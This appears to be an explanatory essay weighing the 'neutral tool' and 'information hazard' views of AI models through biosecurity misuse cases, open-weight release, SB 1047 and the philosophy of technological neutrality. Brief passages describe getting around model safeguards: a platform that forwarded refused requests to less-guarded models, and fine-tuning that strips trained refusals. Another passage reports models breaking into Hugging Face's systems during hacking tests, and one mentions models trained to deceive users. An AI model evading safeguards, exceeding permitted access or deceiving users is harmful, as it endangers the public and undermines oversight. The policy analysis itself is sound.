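# Are AI models neutral tools? Information hazards and ordinary technology compared

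## What is being compared: tools, AI models and dangerous information

Many of the people who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence describe an AI model as a neutral tool. They compare the models behind ChatGPT or Claude to a hammer, which can frame a house or break a window. On this tool view, a model is a general-purpose instrument, so regulation should apply to its uses and blame should fall on whoever misuses it. Other people compare models to nuclear weapons designs and some pathogen research, which governments have long tried to keep from spreading. They hold the hazard view, that some knowledge or capabilities are dangerous enough to justify limits on their creation or spread, whoever the user is.

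The two camps disagree even about ordinary requests. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that an experiment with a virus has failed, describes the conditions and asks what went wrong. They may be developing a vaccine, or they may want the virus for an attack. The request and the correct answer can be the same in both cases.

On the tool view, the developer owes this person a working product and an honest account of its faults, roughly what the maker of a laboratory instrument owes a buyer. If the person is an attacker, the criminal law already covers the attack. Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote the paper behind a training method that he credits as the basis of today's language models, leans this way but would ask for more. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argues that lawmakers should leave the publication of models alone and regulate the services that run them, which can include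 human oversight and automatic checks on requests and answers. On his version, a company that runs a chatbot might well have a duty to check the virology question, but someone who only publishes a model would not.

On the hazard view, the developer's duty starts before anyone asks the model for help. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepts a duty to identify, measure and reduce the prospects for misuse. (LLMs are large language models, which learn chiefly from text.) *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), goes further. It calls for developers of powerful biological models to verify who their users are, so that they can help vaccine researchers without also helping anonymous strangers.

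In May 2026, someone asked Claude to help prepare a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity, and Anthropic's screening software blocked the request. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that the company acknowledged that such research has legitimate applications, including vaccines. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found a link to a military research institute. The request had also come through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed requests Claude refused to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

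The case is one of five on biology in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company did not know whether the researchers it had cut off were trying to develop a weapon, and that it acted because they had evaded geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. That seems fairly weak evidence of intent, since a scientist in a restricted country might do the same just to get access. Anthropic says it applies strict thresholds to dangerous biology requests even where that blocks some legitimate ones, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

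### Models, weights and applications

A language model starts out as a large set of random numbers. During training, a program converts a passage of text into numbers, combines them with the model's own numbers to predict the next word, and compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to bring the prediction closer, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers can also adjust the weights for a particular purpose by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

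Howard prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, starting with 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, to show that weights do nothing by themselves. The code that runs the model is fewer than 300 lines long. He is right, but the same is true of a weapon blueprint, and Howard grants that people can use weights to cause harm.

An application is the product that someone builds around a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of an application, which it calls a "system". ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. The difference matters for the virology question because there are safeguards in both the application and the model. Filters in the application can stop a request before it reaches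 the model, or stop the answer before it reaches the user. Developers also train models to decline certain requests, which changes the models' weights.

How much of this protection remains depends on how the developer makes the model available. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access. In the first four, usually called closed, the developer keeps the model entirely private, offers it through a single application, lets outside programs send it requests, or additionally lets customers fine-tune it on the developer's terms. At the fifth level, called open-weight, anyone may download the weights. The sixth adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions. Only the seventh is "open source" in the full sense, although people often apply the term to any model they can download.

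A person who asks a closed model the virology question has to send it to a computer that the developer or a host controls. The operator can screen the question, record it, ban the account, or install a better filter for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the same person can run everything on a private machine, where nobody else sees the question. The download includes the refusals that the developer trained into the weights but not the application's filters, and Howard estimates that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can change a model's behaviour entirely. The developer also cannot recall the weights. A hosting site can remove its copy, which deters casual users, but other copies stay in circulation.

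The same properties help the vaccine researcher. She can keep unpublished data on her own computer, adapt the model to her work, examine how it behaves, and continue using it without a company's permission. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so neither she nor an attacker would give up much performance by using an open-weight model.

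An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A chatbot might explain why an experiment failed, while an agent could also search the literature, run an analysis program, read the output and try again. According to GovAI, some developers of specialised biological models leave sensitive data out of training, but an agent that is good at programming can fine-tune such a model and recover some of the missing capability. The comparison with a hammer also fits agents less well, because a carpenter directs every blow, whereas the person who gives an agent a goal may never see most of the steps it takes and so has fewer chances to intervene.

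### Dual-use, information hazard, uplift and tacit knowledge

Something is dual-use if it is useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Both camps apply the word to AI but draw different conclusions from it. Howard writes that models are "fundamentally 'dual use'", like pen and paper, and infers that nobody can control what people do with them. Anthropic infers a duty to measure and reduce the danger. The label can also fit a combination of things better than any one of them. Harvard's Belfer Center describes AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing as layers of a single dual-use "stack". Each layer is useful alone, and together they can turn a digital design into a physical product.

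In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and he distinguishes many types, including the mere idea that something is possible. He explicitly does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not imply that anyone should suppress it. An AI model fits the definition a little awkwardly. It is a file that people can copy, like a document, but it composes answers on demand and can fit them to the particular mistake that the asker describes. It might therefore add to a danger even when every fact in its answer is already public.

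Whether it does is a question about uplift, which is how much using an AI model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it. If the person with the failed experiment could have found the remedy just as quickly in a textbook, the model's answer gave no uplift, however expert it looked. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well participants do when some have a model and others have, for example, only the internet. In biology they usually have to substitute harmless procedures for the dangerous ones, because laws and treaties restrict the real tasks and the results could be hazardous to publish.

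Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from one another, and that written instructions do not fully convey. A laboratory worker may recognise a spoiled culture at a glance without being able to say how. If attackers mostly lack this kind of skill, a model that only repeats published text will not help them much, and for that reason several tests concentrate on troubleshooting. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and they conclude that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. Other results are less uniform:

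| Test | Human comparison | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, OpenAI models | 40% (human average) | All scored higher |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory protocols, OpenAI models | 42% (median of 19 scientists with PhDs) | All scored lower |
| Laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens, 13 models | 31% (human experts) | 48.3% to 61% |

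The figures in the upper two rows come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models. Those in the bottom row come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whose publisher was comparing its own model, Beam, with others. All three tests are based on answers to questions. They give some reason to think that models can diagnose a problem described to them, but much less reason to think that a novice could then carry out the remedy in the lab.

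### Three questions in one phrase

People who call an AI model a "neutral tool" may be answering any of three questions: whether the model itself contains values, whether its developer is responsible when someone misuses it, and whether anyone should limit its spread. They often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three, usually by arguing that because a model has no values of its own, its developer is blameless and its release should be unrestricted.

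Bostrom's pathogen sequence shows why that does not follow. Imagine a virologist who regards the sequence as a string of letters that describes a molecule and has no moral content. She also thinks that the colleague who worked it out to design a vaccine would bear no blame if a stranger misused it. She still wants the database that holds it to admit only researchers with verified identities. These three views are consistent. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security takes a similar position on access to risky virus data in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), saying that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should be posting the data anonymously.

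Each question depends on different considerations. Whether artifacts contain values is a philosophical question that measuring a model's abilities will not settle. The maker's responsibility depends largely on what the maker could foresee and control, so a company that runs a chatbot and can see the virology request is in a different position from one that published weights a year ago. The case for limiting spread depends on uplift, on how much the limits would hinder the vaccine researcher, and on whether they would stop an attacker who can go to another model. A person might think that an artifact is full of values and still oppose any limit on it, as many people do with political pamphlets.

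"Neutral" also has a political sense. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to buy language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", by which officials meant that a model's answers should not favour one side's doctrine. Chinese rules require nearly the opposite. Howard quotes a requirement that model outputs "adhere to the correct political direction", and reports that Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie. Other developers then fine-tuned Qwen 2 for about 0.03% of its original training time. The altered model called Taiwan a sovereign state with disputed status and gave an estimate of a million or more people in the camps. The Chinese government would not consider those answers neutral either, which suggests that a standard of political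 neutrality is hard to apply.

A model's political even-handedness has little bearing on how it answers the virology request. A model that gives a balanced account of Taiwan could still tell an attacker why the lab culture failed, while one that follows a party line might refuse. Howard recognizes that developers can train a political outlook into a model, but he still argues that the law should not regulate its release.

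## The case for treating models as general-purpose tools

People who hold the tool view make four main arguments against restricting models. The maker of a general-purpose device cannot foresee or prevent every use of it. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that the model cannot see. Criminal law already punishes people who misuse tools. Finally, legal duties on makers favour the largest companies, which concentrates power. Joseph Pitt defends the philosophical claim that artifacts contain no values, but none of these arguments depends on it.

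### What a maker can foresee

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls it the most prominent American proposal for regulating models directly. The final version covered the largest models. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to explain how they would test for and reduce the risk of such harms. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

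Howard's *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) objects to an early version of the bill, arguing that a model is general-purpose software, like a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. The developer of a browser cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, and Howard thinks the creator of a model cannot either. He first set out this reasoning in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), his reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Anyone with a computer can email a blackmail threat, and an engineer could prevent that only by building something much less useful than a computer. Howard argues that a developer who must guarantee that nobody misuses a model similarly has to withhold the model itself and offer a narrow service instead, such as ChatGPT.

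Testing before release does not remove the difficulty. An essay in Fortune (2026) points out that regulators who rely on such tests would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that do not yet exist. The essay still calls for more oversight, through continuous evaluation of AI systems in real use, modeled on the rules for driving and medicine.

Howard's argument works well against a law that demands a guarantee, but less well against the final text of SB 1047, because a developer can take reasonable care without foreseeing everything. Browser developers cannot stop fraud, but people still expect them to fix known security holes. Howard's own account of ordinary liability allows for this, since he writes that toolmakers generally stay out of trouble unless they "were negligent or otherwise clearly and directly contributed" to the harm. So he and the bill's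 supporters may disagree mostly about what counts as negligence when someone publishes a powerful model.

### What the model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument that would hold even if the maker were very diligent. Their example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that lures someone into opening a malicious page or file. Suppose the attacker asks a model for a message telling a particular employee about an urgent deadline and asking her to click a link. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to an individual.

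But a real manager might send exactly the same message. The harmful part is the web page the link opens, which the attacker never has to show the model. The model cannot tell the two requests apart, so a developer who wanted it to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defence at the receiving end. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can check the link, and they work just as well against phishing that a human wrote.

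Other kinds of misuse follow the same pattern. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A request to explain a poem can look the same whether or not it is for someone's homework. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a developer could be sure of giving no help only by blocking all bioengineering. They also thought that the necessary information was already online and that the hard part was the physical work, a claim that researchers have since tested.

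They concede some exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so the model needs no further context to refuse. Reproducing copyrighted text that the model has memorised is another. They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures that involve no misuse, and that training models to refuse is still worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of adults made without their consent as an exception too. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented, so the case fits the rule. They accepted the correction but added that refusing to produce any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff that many developers make, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

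That seems right, and it changes the argument. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when the model cannot identify the bad requests, then the model's ignorance does not settle whether it should answer. The decision depends on costs. For a given type of request, let *p* be the share that comes from people who would use the answer to do harm, *H* the average harm that a refusal to one of them would prevent, and *B* the average benefit that a legitimate user would lose. Refusing everyone does more good than harm when

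*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one request in a million is malicious, refusal is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents, *H*, is at least about a million times the benefit each legitimate user loses. Phishing emails fall far short of that, especially because *H* is small when the attacker could easily write the email himself. A request for help in making a virus more transmissible might well qualify, because a pandemic could kill millions of people and few legitimate users ask for such help. *H* is still close to zero, however, if the attacker can get the same answer from a textbook or another model. We therefore can't infer much about biology from the phishing example, because whether refusal is worthwhile in biology depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do.

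Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor along similar lines. He thinks that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He says that choosing among these takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach do not help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and O'Keefe grants that they make several important points. They differ on how common the exceptions are, which probably matters most for dangerous biology.

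The argument from context also creates a problem for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than judging each request as it comes in. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, and sometimes at an attack that has already happened. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic found the link to a military institute, which the grant application did not reveal. But only someone who runs the model for other people can see this evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the law should require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would not catch an attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own machine, because he would be the host and would not report himself.

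They argue that developers profit from the good uses of AI and so should morally bear some of the costs of the bad ones, rather than leaving all the blame with users. However, they know of no legal tool that would make developers bear those costs.

### Punishing the person who misuses the tool

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Matt Perault (2025) argues that someone who hurts another person with a hammer can be punished, but lawmakers do not write separate rules for making hammers. Murder is a crime whatever weapon is used. He gives the internet as a precedent. Congress did not put legal duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and developers built freely on them, but anyone who used them to break the law was still liable.

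On this view, most of the necessary law already exists. Fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive trade practices are illegal with or without AI, and Perault would spend money on training prosecutors to handle such cases before passing new statutes. Chisholm (2026) takes the same view in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. An article in Tech Policy Press offers HIPAA, the American health privacy law, as an example of existing law covering AI. HIPAA is older than the widespread use of algorithms in medicine, but it governs how AI tools handle patient data because it protects the data whatever technology is used.

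Andreessen Horowitz has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It invests in technology startups, including AI developers, and Perault's essay is largely about sparing such companies, which he calls "Little Tech", the cost of complying with rules on models. This interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false. Howard reaches much the same position from the perspective of open-source software.

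The claim that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it, and not by how companies make it, is false as a general rule. It is roughly true of hammers and internet protocols, but makers of cars, aircraft and medicines have to meet safety standards whatever their customers intend. The history of regulation therefore does not settle whether a model is more like a hammer or an aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for binding rules on AI modelled on those for cars, aircraft and medicines.

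Punishment also comes after the harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. The Los Angeles Times columnist who reports this doubts that people like Altman can be trusted to strike that balance, and points out that regulation of technology has almost always come well after the damage was plain. Hydraulic mining, in which miners blasted hillsides with water to reach gold, had already devastated the Sacramento Valley when a court in effect banned it in 1884. Federal rules on coal dust date from 1969, more than a century after doctors identified black lung.

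A society can recover from a good deal of fraud while its courts catch up, so Altman's trade may be reasonable for ordinary crimes. It looks much worse for a pandemic, because no court could compensate the victims and the threat of prison is unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to die or who works for a foreign government.

New harms can also expose gaps in old law. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* notes that in 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The act fits Perault's approach fairly well, since he accepts new laws that address a demonstrated harm. The article, by a legal scholar, proposes starting instead from interests such as privacy, equality and safety, then placing duties on whichever systems, organisations and people affect them, which could well include a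 model's developer.

Howard also argues for regulating only uses because models "cannot cause harm without being used", so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal tests of their hacking ability. A court would have had no outside user to punish. Howard could answer that connecting a model to tools is already a use of it, and on his definition it probably is. But then much of what developers do before release counts as use, and a law on use would have to cover it.

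He would also add safeguards at the points where digital help could lead to physical harm. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he thinks securing every such printer would be a big job, but much smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He would require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it and, in some cases, to pass safety checks first. These substantial controls resemble what other writers call resilience.

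### Who can afford the rules

Howard worries that a law demanding the guarantee he thinks no developer can give would concentrate power. The public would get a restricted service while a few companies kept the full model. Their employees could study it, fine-tune it and use it to build the next one, so the companies' lead would grow. Everyone else who wants power would then have a strong motive to obtain the weights, by theft or bribery if necessary, or to train a rival model, which Howard estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million. He concludes that such rules would keep the technology from law-abiding people but not from criminals, large corporations or states. He thinks a licensing board would make matters worse, because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world and the companies would try to capture the board.

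He argues that if AI stops improving, ordinary liability is enough and licensing is unnecessary. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks the outcome to fear most is a handful of organisations controlling it. He would instead give everyone access, because he believes most people are decent and will use AI to defend themselves and each other.

The second half of this is open to doubt because it depends on many defenders being able to keep up with a few attackers who have the same tools. That may be true in computer security, where one person can find a flaw and everybody can install the fix. It is less obviously true of disease, where a single successful attack could be enough and vaccines take time to make. But his fear of concentration does not depend on that assumption, and people who want to restrict models should take that fear seriously.

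Some of the concentration has happened without licensing. Two years after Howard wrote, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that only five to ten American firms could build them. Howard had expected that volunteers might link their gaming computers to train large models, which would make limits on computing power impossible to enforce. So far, independent developers have not caught up this way. Competition to the leading closed models comes mainly from well-funded companies that publish their weights.

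Small companies also object to the cost of compliance, which takes lawyers, audits and fees. Howard expected that liability for general-purpose tools would leave only big businesses able to make them. Legislators can deal with much of this by setting a threshold. SB 1047 came to apply only to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train, and a company that can spend that much on one training run can presumably afford to comply. The commentary *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II* complains that many of the bill's opponents ignored the threshold entirely.

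The same commentary treats the effect on open-weight models as a more serious problem, and no threshold solves it. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected to a provision requiring developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot do this, however rich the company is. A law that requires such control therefore bans open release above the threshold, whether or not its drafters intended that.

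The strongest practical objection to SB 1047 rests on the same fact that people gave as their main reason for wanting the bill. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported it, describes in Fortune (2024) an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. Bengio, who calls himself a lifelong supporter of open source, thinks that society cannot wait until after release to act on much more capable models.

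Howard later softened his criticism of the bill. A California legislative committee told him that the problems he found came from a mistake in the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, and that the definition was originally meant to cover whole systems, as he had recommended.

### Rules for models, uses and companies

The debate is often about whether to regulate models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a third option, regulating the companies that build the most advanced systems.

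| What the rule targets | What brings someone under it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A property of the model, such as the computation used to train it | SB 1047, California: more than 10²⁶ operations | Small models can become very capable in other ways |
| Uses | A type of decision or activity | HB 1709, Texas: decisions that materially affect access to services or jobs | Burdens ordinary businesses and misses dangers that arise in training |
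| Companies | A property of the developer, such as its spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text: more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Misses dangerous models from smaller developers |

A good trigger for rules on models is hard to find. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the leading models at programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations used in training is also hard, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic problem that people can use one model in many fields, so a rule on the model may not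 track where the risk arises.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same incentive in safety testing. A company may prefer not to discover a kind of misuse it cannot prevent, because it would then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that can do harm. They want outsiders to run the tests.

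Rules on how AI is used can reach much further than rules on models, even though they sound lighter. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from the developers, distributors and business users of AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and much else. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm would influence who saw the advertisement. Ball's earlier *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights another writer's thesis that regulating by use often produces a far broader scope. This objection applies more to new laws like HB 1709 than to Perault's position, since he mostly wants to enforce existing laws.

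A more serious difficulty is that some dangers are already in the model before anyone uses it. If training leaves a model inclined to deceive people, its users can seldom detect this and may be the victims. Even the essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* proposes a separate tier for dual-use hazards, which suggests that some capabilities still need special treatment when regulation generally focuses on uses.

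Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of the argument from context, including that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. They infer that the law should address the companies that run those systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines, by contrast, do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one. Rules on companies could also cover the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee, which rules on models would miss. Such rules might require developers to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of their models, so nobody would need to define what counts as a new model.

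They leave open how strict the rules should be, which could mean anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also favours rules on companies and on who controls data and computing power. He argues that product liability is a poor fit for AI because a company gets no credit under it for the people its system has helped.

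American practice has been less orderly than any of these proposals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They also describe a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new government agency with powers over competition and data as well as safety.

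Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle a company that split itself up to stay under the spending limit, since judges already see through such arrangements in banking and bankruptcy. They are less confident about dangerous capabilities that spread well beyond the largest developers. A billion-dollar threshold would not cover a small company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government might then have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models. They consider this a serious risk to personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international cooperation. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate the models themselves.

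## Whether any technology is neutral

People who call AI a tool often assume the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that artifacts contain no values and that only their uses can be good or bad. Heyndels observes in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) that people mostly treat the thesis as obvious and seldom argue for it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt argued for it in 2014, and recent critics have focused on his version.

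### Pitt's argument and the blueprint

Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's argument roughly like this:

1. If an artifact contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining it.
2. Nobody can identify values by examining an artifact.
3. Therefore artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

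Pitt argues that nobody can find values in an artifact. He challenges anyone who thinks that a road bridge expresses its designer's racism to point to that value in the blueprint. They might point to the arrow that marks the bridge's height, but the arrow only gives a distance, and the blueprint is full of other distances, such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees no principled way to call one of these numbers a value and not the others. When he looks at the finished bridge, he sees only bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

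Pitt adds that one object can mean different things to different people. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose values the stadium contains, if it contains any.

The "trivial sense" in Pitt's conclusion covers ordinary engineering choices. Engineers who choose a cheaper and less proven way to cast a concrete ceiling have weighed money against safety, and the ceiling reflects their choice. Pitt accepts this, but he thinks all human decisions involve values, so we learn nothing specific to technology from it. Miller replies that technology is special because it lasts. The New York subway has many staircases and few lifts, and making it accessible now would mean digging much of it up again, whatever today's New Yorkers think about disability. This durability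 is a good reason to care about design choices. Still, Pitt could say that only the staircases have lasted, and that the values were only ever in the people who approved the plans.

Heyndels points out that Pitt's claim covers all possible artifacts, since Pitt holds that they *cannot* contain values. One convincing counterexample, even an imaginary one, would therefore refute it. But critics of the claim can accept that hammers and many other artifacts are neutral, so they would still have to examine a language model separately.

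### Bridges, dikes and guns

The bridge in Pitt's challenge comes from Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses built unusually low overpasses above the Long Island parkways so that buses could not pass under them, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on buses away from the beaches. Other writers have disputed this history. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Heyndels reports that Bernward Joerges has challenged that evidence. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that the story is true. The critics don't need it to be, because a hypothetical example would support their argument equally well.

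The dispute over Moses's bridges is still instructive because nobody is trying to settle it by measuring them. If Moses had ordered the same height just to save money, the blueprints would be identical, and historians would have to look for the difference in evidence of his intentions. This gives Pitt some support, since it suggests that the racism was in Moses's intentions rather than in the bridges themselves.

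Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, use the example of a sea dike, which leaves less doubt about intentions. A dike protects people from floods, and in the passage that Miller quotes, they argue that this function can hardly be separated from the value of safety. Whether a knife's cutting is good, by contrast, depends on what the user wants. Pitt could insist that a dike only holds back water and that safety is something the people behind it care about, but he would then be describing the dike only as a physical object and leaving out why it is there.

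In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects to the view that an artifact's values come from its function and its designers' intentions, because such values would be hard to discover and could never change. Klenk would instead look at which actions an artifact makes more likely in given circumstances. For AI models, this would make the question about values similar to the question about uplift, because both would depend on what people do with a model that they would not have done without it.

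Verbeek, another philosopher of technology, starts from the person using the artifact. He argues that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and an opponent a potential victim, so the person and the gun share the agency behind a shooting. Miller objects that people experience the same object differently. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would sooner or later fire the gun if he kept carrying it. An argument that depends on Canada's experience may not persuade people whose experience was more like Miller's.

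*On Guns and other Devices* points out that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. This holds even if the objection is right, and however any particular owner feels. But a defender of neutrality can accept it, because it concerns the effects of spreading an object and not what the object contains.

### Finding values through function

Miller's own proposal, which he calls the Values-Principle, deals with the blueprint more directly. An artifact embodies a value if it has a function that involves that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. One of his examples is the furnaces in Nazi death camps. An engineer could see from the drawings that they had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and, unlike an ordinary crematorium, did not keep each person's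 ashes separate for the mourners.

The requirement that nothing else justifies a feature also provides a principled way to distinguish one number in a blueprint from another, which Pitt thought was impossible. A roadbed has to be deep enough to carry traffic, but an overpass that is far lower than usual for no engineering reason needs some other explanation.

Miller does not claim that the principle covers every case. In 2009 a widely watched video showed an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. Presumably the makers added no component in order to exclude him, so the principle does not apply, but Miller thinks the failure may reveal what they took for granted about their users.

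Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks several of Miller's arguments fail. For example, Miller argues that an artifact can contain values that people cannot identify. He cites city benches with dividers that stop homeless people from sleeping on them, which passers-by rarely notice. Heyndels replies that a value can be hard to notice without being impossible to identify.

Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artifact as a mere physical object. A physicist can give a hammer's mass and shape, but nobody can call it a bad hammer without knowing what hammers are for. Historians and sociologists regularly find evidence of an artifact's function by investigating what its designers intended, how people mostly use it now, and what it does that nobody intended, as with the HP camera. When the function is morally good or bad, evidence of the function is also evidence of the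 value. Heyndels's account also allows values to change, which answers Klenk's complaint. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but if killing became its main use, the value it embodied could change.

This is probably the best answer to Pitt, but it requires giving up the assumption in his challenge that the values are in the object by itself. They are instead in the object together with its history and use. Pitt might say that he never denied that. Much of the remaining disagreement is then about how much of the history counts as part of the artifact.

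### Testing a language model

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a language model acquires a point of view in layers, from its training text to the current conversation. Miller's principle applies to a model's weights because a computer has to store them physically, as electrical or magnetic states. The principle gives different results at different stages of training.

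Developers first choose the training data. They include most of the text because a model needs a great deal of it to learn language. That reason is sufficient, so the choice does not count as value-laden under Miller's principle. Filtering is different, because someone has to decide what to leave out. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of C4, a large collection of text whose makers tried to filter out harmful material and in doing so removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. This resembles the HP camera case. Nobody intended the exclusion, so it falls outside Miller's principle, but Heyndels could count it as a harmful unintended function. Other developers choose a viewpoint deliberately. Te Hiku Media builds Māori language models from text that the Māori community governs under its own licence, and community control is part of the purpose.

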